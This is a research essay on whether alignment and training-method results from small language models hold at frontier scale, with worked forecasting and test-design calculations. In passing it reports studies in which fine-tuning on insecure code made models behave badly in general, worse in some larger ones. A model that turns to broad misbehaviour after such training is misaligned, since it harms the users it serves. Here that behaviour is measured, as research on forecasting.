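| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
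| IPO | 14.9 | 21.1 | not run | 5.5 |
| KTO | 14.3 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 17.9 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| SimPO | 6.5 | 7.5 | −3.8 | 10.0 |

Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the algorithms' order almost exactly reverses. A line through the five data points has a slope of about −0.5. Luck in the small study can't explain a negative slope, because noise flattens a slope towards zero but doesn't push it below. The standard deviation between seeds at 1.5 billion parameters was also below 2 points for every algorithm in the table, while the gains ranged over nearly 16 points. Switching to log-odds makes little difference, with supervised fine-tuning falling from 0.97 to 0.03 and SimPO rising from 0.33 to 0.66.

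It is less clear whether size caused the reversal, because the scorer accepted only answers in a particular format. With a more flexible scorer, SimPO comes fourth of the five at 7 billion parameters instead of first, although supervised fine-tuning still drops from first to last. The problem is worse at 3 billion, where the choice of scorer determines whether supervised fine-tuning helped at all. The training raised the starting model's strict score from 10.7% but cut its flexible score from 62.9% to 44%.

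Li also changed the training method with model size, updating all the parameters of the smaller models but using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, on the largest. The two methods gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, so LoRA probably isn't the main cause, but Li couldn't train all the parameters at 7 billion. A software bug had also fed the examples to the model in the same order whatever the seed. Li fixed it and repeated the runs at 1.5 billion and some at 3 billion, but each 7-billion result still comes from effectively one run. Li did not run the algorithm that worked best at 1.5 billion, a form of reinforcement learning, at either of the larger sizes.

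Li's largest experiment compared DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds each, but only at 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show whether rankings change with model size. It can show how much of a ranking is luck. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, not even the top one, ORPO, which led by 4.1 points.

We can apply the drug formula to these results, leaving out two algorithms, including SimPO, that did much worse than the rest. The average scores of the other 18 have a variance of about 5.8, and single runs of the same algorithm have a variance of about 5.7. Averaging five runs reduces the variance from noise to 1.1, so real differences between algorithms account for about 4.7. A laboratory that ran each variant once should therefore expect the leader to keep about 45% of its lead on a retest at the same size. If the retest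 used a bigger model, the laboratory could easily blame the whole drop on size.

With five runs each, the algorithms should keep about 80% of their leads. That puts ORPO roughly 3 points above DPO, so I wouldn't take the lack of significance as evidence that the variants are equally good.

The noise estimate is rough, though. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 algorithms ended with identical training losses for every seed, which is hard to reconcile with their differing scores.

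### Larger students of weak teachers

The scale factor can also depend on the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced a metric called performance gap recovered and tracked it across models related to GPT-4, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They first trained the students on the weak teacher's labels without any special technique.

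The PGR rose with student size on 22 sets of language problems and was often above 50% for the largest students. It fell with student size on chess puzzles. It was usually around 10%, and almost never above 20%, on the preference data behind ChatGPT. A scale factor measured on one of these tasks would therefore have been wrong for the other two.

PGR on chess declines partly because of how it is calculated. The ceiling in the formula rises as the student gets bigger. With the weakest teachers, accuracy on chess stayed nearly flat across student sizes, so bigger students recovered a smaller share of a larger gap.

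Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagrees with the teacher. For small students, this worked slightly worse than plain training. For the largest student with the weakest teacher, it raised the median PGR on language problems from about 25% to nearly 80%. A lab that tried the method only on small students would have dropped it. The likely reason for the difference is that a student's own judgement is more useful when the student knows much more than its teacher.

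Chess puzzles gave a milder example, in which training a chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next, helped mainly when the final student was large. The same method did little for language problems and nothing for the preference data.

### Settings tuned at one size

An apparent effect of model size may be an effect of tuning. Researchers have debated this in detail for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW is the usual choice, and several newer optimisers are meant to produce equally good models with less data or computation.

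Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Measured as the speed gained over AdamW, the effect fell from 40% to 10%, a scale factor of 0.25. They also found that many earlier claims of a doubling in speed came from a weak baseline. Tuning only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, could make a commonly used version of AdamW twice as fast.

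*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern for SOAP, one of the new optimisers. Its advantage was smaller at 720 million parameters than at 124 or 210 million. The batch size also changed, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of model size.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, reached the opposite conclusion. The best learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) change as a model gets wider, and the researchers worked out rules for adjusting both. With those rules, three of the new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the small model's settings, the advantage quickly disappeared. Doubling or halving the settings on the larger models gave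 no improvement, which suggests the rules gave settings close to the best available.

The earlier study also adjusted its settings for model size, using a fitted formula. But at 1.2 billion parameters it checked that formula with a full search only for AdamW, so the newer optimisers may have been at a disadvantage at that size. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data. Small errors matter a lot in these comparisons, since Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in training loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation. The dispute isn't settled, but it shows that poor tuning at the larger size could turn a scale factor near 1 into one near 0.25.

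O'Brien and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their method worked best at the model size they tuned it on, which was the middle of the three they tested. They tuned it at 120 billion parameters, where 300 million tokens of documents worked best and six times as many raised the rate of harmful advice from 26% to 38%. The tuned recipe was ineffective at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion it reduced broad misbehaviour but hardly changed the rate of harmful advice.

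Most alignment researchers tune a method on the small model, so they will tend to underestimate how well it could work on a large one. The lower estimate is still the right forecast for a company that can't afford to tune the method again at frontier scale.

Research on how to choose training data suggests the same conclusion. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data usually had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found only modest agreement between small and large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75, but the agreement improved when the small models used a much lower learning rate. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), small models better predicted which data would suit a model with a billion parameters when the benchmark's score differences between models were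 large relative to its random variation.

### Effects beyond the sizes tested

Some alignment methods seem to work better on larger models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preference data in stages beat ordinary DPO on three sizes of Qwen3, by a margin that grew with model size. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that average safety scores rose by 19.6 points at 14 billion parameters and 25.7 points at 32 billion. Both models ended above 99%, so the second gain is larger mainly because the larger model started lower.

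A scale factor (β) above 1 can hide selection bias. In the first example, luck inflated a true effect of about 0.75 to a score of 1.0. If β were 1.33, the larger model would also score about 1.0, and the researcher might conclude that neither luck nor size had mattered.

Harm can also grow with model size, so a small model may show no harm for a method to prevent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and measured how badly they behaved in general. The smallest models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, hardly changed, while a DeepSeek model with 671 billion showed the largest effect. An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found no significant trend with size. The newer trend depends mostly on a few models above 200 billion parameters, which differ from the others in more than size. Still, a researcher who assumed that the earlier result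 held for frontier models would probably have missed the problem.

Extrapolation is risky even when the trend looks smooth. Suppose a laboratory compares models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and finds that the effect in the larger model is 90% as large, with a 95% interval from 80% to 100%. A trillion parameters is about eight doublings from 4 billion. If the effect shrank by the same proportion with each doubling, 43% of it would remain at a trillion parameters, with an interval from 17% to 100%. Two sizes are also too few to check whether the rate of decline is constant.

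Wen, Hall and colleagues tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted a curve to 16 runs. The curve predicted that Muon, one of the fastest optimisers on small models, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Kimi K2's developers had already trained a trillion-parameter model with a version of Muon, which shows that the optimiser is usable at that size, but not that it is faster than AdamW there.

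*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that researchers can't establish whether results from small models hold at larger sizes without doing larger runs. Some of those runs can be below frontier scale. Testing the same methods at 4, 30 and 200 billion parameters would show whether the scale factor is steady over most of the range up to frontier scale, leaving researchers to guess about only the last two or three doublings in model size.

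## Making a prediction and checking it

Suppose a paper reports that a new method closes 60% of the gap between a small model's score and a perfect score, and a company wants to know whether to try the method in production training. Too few results have been published to base the forecast on real data, so every number below is illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Mean of the effect distribution (η) | 0.15 |
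| Standard deviation of the effect distribution (σ) | 0.20 |
| Result in the paper, as a closed fraction (s) | 0.60 |
| Standard error of that result (σ_S) | 0.10 |
| Constant shift on the large model (α) | 0 |
| Scale factor (β) | 0.6 |
| Unpredictable scatter between model sizes (ω) | 0.15 |
| Standard error of the large test (σ_L) | 0.05 |

The first step corrects for luck, using the formula from Qu and colleagues:

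share of the lead kept = 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.80

adjusted estimate = 0.15 + 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.51

The second step allows for model size. After the paper's result, the true small-model effect still has a variance of 0.008, so

large-model prediction = 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.31

standard deviation = √(0.6² × 0.008 + 0.15²) = 0.16

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from ω. Even a perfect measurement on the small model would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.15.

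The large test adds its own chance error, which brings the standard deviation of its result to 0.17. The result should fall between −0.02 and 0.63 about 95% of the time. It has about an 89% chance of being statistically significant, which requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.10. Someone who used the 0.60 without adjusting it would have thought success almost certain.

### The inputs that matter most

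The calculation so far assumes that effects on large models vary smoothly around 0.31. But a method can also fail completely, for example because a later stage of training undoes it. If there is a 40% chance of that, the chance of a significant gain falls to about 55%:

0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 2.5% ≈ 55%

The 2.5% is the chance that a useless method shows a significant benefit by luck. The average prediction falls to 0.18, but the true effect is probably either zero or around 0.31, so the average is a poor predictor of what the company will see.

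The paper's result may also come from the best-scoring of 20 variants. If the variants were equally good and had independent errors, luck would add about 0.19 to the winning score, so the company should subtract that and start from 0.41. The adjusted estimate is then 0.36 and the prediction is 0.21. This prediction is slightly too low because the best of 20 scores varies less than a single score does, and allowing for that would raise it to 0.24.

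The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same, except in the last row.

| Change | Predicted effect | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 89% |
| Mean of the effect distribution is 0.05, not 0.15 | 0.29 | 88% |
| Standard deviation of the effect distribution is 0.10, not 0.20 | 0.23 | 78% |
| Standard error in the paper is 0.20, not 0.10 | 0.23 | 76% |
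| Result was the best of 20 variants | 0.21 | 76% |
| ω is 0.30, not 0.15 | 0.31 | 75% |
| Scale factor is 0.3, not 0.6 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 40% chance that the effect vanishes | 0.18 | 55% |
| Best of 20, and a 40% chance that the effect vanishes | 0.13 | 46% |

The probability of success depends most on the chance that the effect vanishes, and the predicted size of the effect depends most on the scale factor. These two inputs also have the least data. Only three methods have published tests inside a company's own training pipeline, and the effect vanished in one of them. Even if those three were a fair sample, the true rate of vanishing could be anywhere from about 7% to 81%.

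Forecasters can also easily count the same failures twice, by estimating β from a set of methods that includes complete failures and then adding a separate chance of failure. A scale factor of 0.6 might mean that every method keeps about 60% of its effect, or that 60% of methods keep all of it and the rest keep none. The average prediction is 0.31 in both cases, but the chance of a significant gain is 89% in the first and only 60% in the second.

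The scatter, ω, is also a guess. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) treats the similar spread between an original study and its repeat as uncertain, whereas Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, fix it at a default value. If ω is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, the chance of a significant gain barely changes, at 88%, but the 95% range for the result widens to between −0.15 and 0.76.

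### Scoring a series of forecasts

A forecast is a fair test only if the company writes it down before seeing the results of the large run. The record should include the effect distribution, the scale factor, the scatter and the benchmark that will be used to judge the forecast. Qu and colleagues advise settling the prior before the small study ends. The company can't do that if the paper is already out, but it can ask someone who hasn't read the paper to choose the comparable methods.

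One result says little about whether the forecast was any good. In the example, even a large test that found no effect at all would fall within the 95% range. The company needs a series of forecasts, and more than one way of scoring them:

- **Coverage:** about 95% of results should fall inside their 95% ranges.
- **Direction:** about half of the results should be below the prediction. If most are, the discount is too small.
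- **Continuous ranked probability score:** this measures how far the forecast distribution was from the result, and lower is better. It penalises forecasts that are too vague as well as ones that are too confident.
- **Brier score:** this is the squared difference between the stated chance of success and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Always saying 50% gives 0.25.

Suppose the large test gives a result of 0.20. The forecast of 0.31 gets a continuous ranked probability score of 0.07. A forecast of 0.60, whose spread reflects only the two tests' standard errors, gets 0.34.

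Pawel and Held used these scores to compare forecasts for 143 pairs of original and repeated studies from psychology, economics, social science and experimental philosophy. One forecast took the original result at face value. The others pulled it towards zero, allowed for differences between studies, or did both. Doing both gave the best continuous scores in all four fields. In psychology and social science, the face-value forecasts' 95% ranges contained only 67–70% of the results, while those from the method that did both contained 88–95%.

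The predicted chances of success were much less accurate. In psychology, the face-value forecasts implied that 55 of 73 repeats would be statistically significant and the best method implied 46, but only 24 were. Pawel and Held had no portfolio of comparable studies, so they based each discount on how many standard errors that study's own result was from zero. With no allowance for differences between studies, a result six standard errors from zero, like the one in our example, would keep 97% of its value, compared with 85% under the portfolio formula.

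People sometimes did better than the formulas. In the social science project, researchers had bet on which of 21 studies would replicate. The market prices had a Brier score of 0.11, against 0.27 for the best formula (lower is better). In economics, with 18 studies, the prices and the best formula did about equally well. A company could also ask its own researchers for forecasts with little effort, since they may know that a method depends on something the production pipeline lacks.

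Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, used whole literatures instead of single studies to forecast the results of two large infant psychology projects, with 104 and 33 sites. They compared forecasts with and without a correction for publication bias. For the correction, they assumed a severity of bias based on evidence from other collections of studies, because estimates from each literature are unstable when there are few studies.

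In simulations with strong publication bias, uncorrected forecasts were too high more than 70% of the time, while corrected ones were too high less than 55% of the time. But no single model had both the most accurate forecasts and the best uncertainty estimates, which is a good reason to use several scores. In the 33-site project, every model's predicted ranges contained fewer results than they should have, probably because the sites differed in ways nobody had recorded.

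### Two simple rivals

The forecasts should be compared with two simple rules. One is to assume that every method will keep its full small-model effect at frontier scale, and the other is to assume that every method will keep the same fraction of it, such as half. Half is a reasonable choice because replications averaged roughly half the original effect in three of the four fields Pawel and Held examined.

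The formula should easily beat the first rule. If the illustrative inputs are right, its squared error would be lower than the rule's by two standard errors after about five large tests of methods like this one.

It is much harder to show that the full calculation predicts better than the flat discount, which halves the reported result. For small studies with a standard error of 0.10, the full calculation predicts 0.02 plus 48% of the reported result, which is almost the same. The two rules differ clearly only when some studies are more precise than others. With a reported result of 0.60, the full calculation predicts 0.34 if the standard error was 0.05 and 0.23 if it was 0.20, while the flat discount predicts 0.30 in both cases. If half the studies had each of these standard errors, it would take more than a hundred large tests for the full calculation's advantage to reach two standard errors.

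So a company with a handful of large tests can learn whether it should discount at all, but not whether this formula predicts better than a flat discount. Until there are many more results, halving every effect may give forecasts about as good as the formula's, provided that half is roughly the right discount.

Old results can add to the evidence if the forecasters haven't seen them. Li and colleagues made their forecasts after the projects had finished, without knowing the results. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* describes a similar exercise. Researchers calculated the chances of success for 17 studies under three models, then compared those chances with the results once the replication teams shared them. Alignment researchers could do this with methods already tested on models of two sizes, by giving forecasters only the small-model results. Tests on medium-sized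 models would supply more cases than tests at frontier scale, though they wouldn't show whether effects persist through a company's full pipeline.

### Questions, seeds and the size of the test

The 89% assumes a large test with a standard error of 0.05, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the large model starts with a score of 60% and, as in the earlier example, the standard error from 200 questions is 3.3 points and the standard deviation between training runs is 4 points. The gap to a perfect score is 40 points, so as fractions of the gap these are about 0.08 and 0.10, both above 0.05.

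| Questions | Training runs | Standard error | Chance of a significant gain | With a 40% chance of vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.13 | 60% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 71% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.08 | 82% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.06 | 86% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.05 | 90% | 55% |

Adding questions is the cheapest improvement. After that, a second training run helps more than any later one. If the method is applied early in training, the comparison model may also need extra runs, which would add to the cost.

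Pawel, Consonni and Held (2022), in *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies*, give a formula for dividing a budget between laboratories and participants when several laboratories repeat one experiment. If we treat training runs as laboratories and test questions as participants, it becomes

questions per run = (spread between questions / spread between runs) × √(cost of a run / cost of a question)

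The spread between questions is the standard error from a single question, about 1.17 here, so the first ratio is about 12. If a run costs as much as 10,000 questions, the best number of questions per run is about 1,200. A frontier training run costs far more than that, so the company should use every good question it has before paying for another run. The formula assumes fresh questions for each run. Reusing the same questions makes extra runs somewhat less useful, because the chance error from the questions doesn't average out across runs.

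Pawel and colleagues also show that a bigger test can't raise the chance of success indefinitely, because some of the uncertainty is about the true effect. In our example, the ceiling is 97%. If the effect had a 40% chance of vanishing, the ceiling would be 59%, and no number of questions or runs would give a company an 80% chance of success before starting. Wiklund and Burman found a similar plateau in phase 2 trials. When half of the drugs did nothing, about half passed, however many patients each trial had.

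If the main worry is that the effect will vanish, the company should test that directly by putting a medium-sized model trained with the new method through the same later stages of training as the production model. If the effect survived, and this reduced the chance of vanishing from 40% to 10%, the chance of a significant gain in the large test would rise from 55% to 81%.

A precise large test is still useful when a method fails. If the effect had a 40% chance of vanishing before the test, a non-significant result with a standard error of 0.05 raises that chance to 86%. A non-significant result from a single run with 2,000 questions raises it to only 69%, because such a run could easily miss an effect that is still there.

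The runs can differ from one another. Li and colleagues recommend that replication projects deliberately vary the conditions they record, since a fully standardised project can't show which conditions matter. A company with two large runs could give one of them more reinforcement learning after the new method. This would measure the average effect less precisely than two identical runs would, but it might give a first hint of why the effect disappears. With only two runs, a difference could still be due to chance, so most such comparisons are better made on a medium-sized model.

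### Dropping methods that would have worked

A company that discounts small-model results will test fewer methods on large models, and some of the methods it rejects would have worked. These mistakes are hard to notice because nobody finds out how a rejected method would have done, whereas a disappointing large test leaves a record.

Suppose a company has 100 methods from the illustrative portfolio, each with a small-model standard error of 0.10 and no separate chance that its effect vanishes on the large model. About 14 of them would close at least 30% of the gap on the large model. If the company tests only methods with a predicted large-model effect of at least 0.25, it tests about seven methods, finds three or four of the 14, and misses at least ten. With a threshold of 0.10, it finds about 11 of the 14 but has to test 46 methods.

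If the company discounts too much, far fewer methods pass the strict threshold. Suppose it wrongly believes that σ is 0.10. It then predicts 0.23 for our method instead of 0.31, and drops the method. Only about one of the 100 methods would still reach 0.25, so a seemingly small error in each forecast can stop the company from testing almost anything.

Drug companies face the same choice after phase 2, and going ahead too readily has large downsides. *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* (2021) cites an estimate that more than 800,000 patients a year may join phase 3 trials that fail. But it also quotes an argument by Lindborg and colleagues that dropping an effective drug usually costs more, in lost revenue, than taking an ineffective one into phase 3.

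The article simulates drug projects from phase 2 to the market, with phase 3 costing about $260 million in the standard case. When the aim is to maximise total expected profit, the best policy is usually to go ahead after quite weak phase 2 results. That assumes a company can pay for as many phase 3 trials as it likes. When the aim is profit per dollar spent, the answer depends on how drugs' true effects vary:

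- If a drug either works as well as hoped or does nothing, the best threshold is about half the hoped-for effect. A middling result often comes from a good drug that was unlucky.
- If effects follow a log-normal distribution, the best threshold is close to the full hoped-for effect. A middling result then usually comes from a mediocre drug, which would earn less.

Frontier companies can run only a few large tests, so the benefit per unit of compute is the more relevant measure. Alignment methods probably fall between the two cases, with many that do almost nothing and some that clearly help, which favours a fairly lenient threshold. The simulations also assume that a drug's true effect in phase 2 perfectly predicts its effect in phase 3. A method's effect on small models is a less reliable predictor of its effect at frontier scale, so a strict threshold will miss more good methods. But each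 large test is also riskier, so a test at an intermediate size, which uses less compute, becomes more attractive.

The company should also avoid applying the discount twice. Erdmann and colleagues found that discounting the result used in the go-ahead decision made almost no difference when they also optimised the threshold, because the best threshold became more lenient to compensate. A company that starts discounting its results but keeps a threshold it set for raw results will reject too many methods.

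Discounting the phase 2 effect was useful for choosing the size of phase 3. The best multiplicative discounts kept between 65% and 80% of the effect, and leaving it undiscounted was never the best option. In one pessimistic scenario, keeping 75% reduced the chance of going to phase 3 from 46% to 38%, made phase 3 about a sixth larger, and raised the expected profit from $7.6 million to $9.9 million. In some optimistic scenarios, the best discount put the planning figure below the true average effect.

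An alignment team could do the same, using its best forecast to decide which methods to test and a more cautious figure to decide how many questions and runs each test needs. It could also test one or two randomly chosen methods from just below the threshold on models of intermediate size. If they do about as well as the methods above the threshold, the threshold is too strict.
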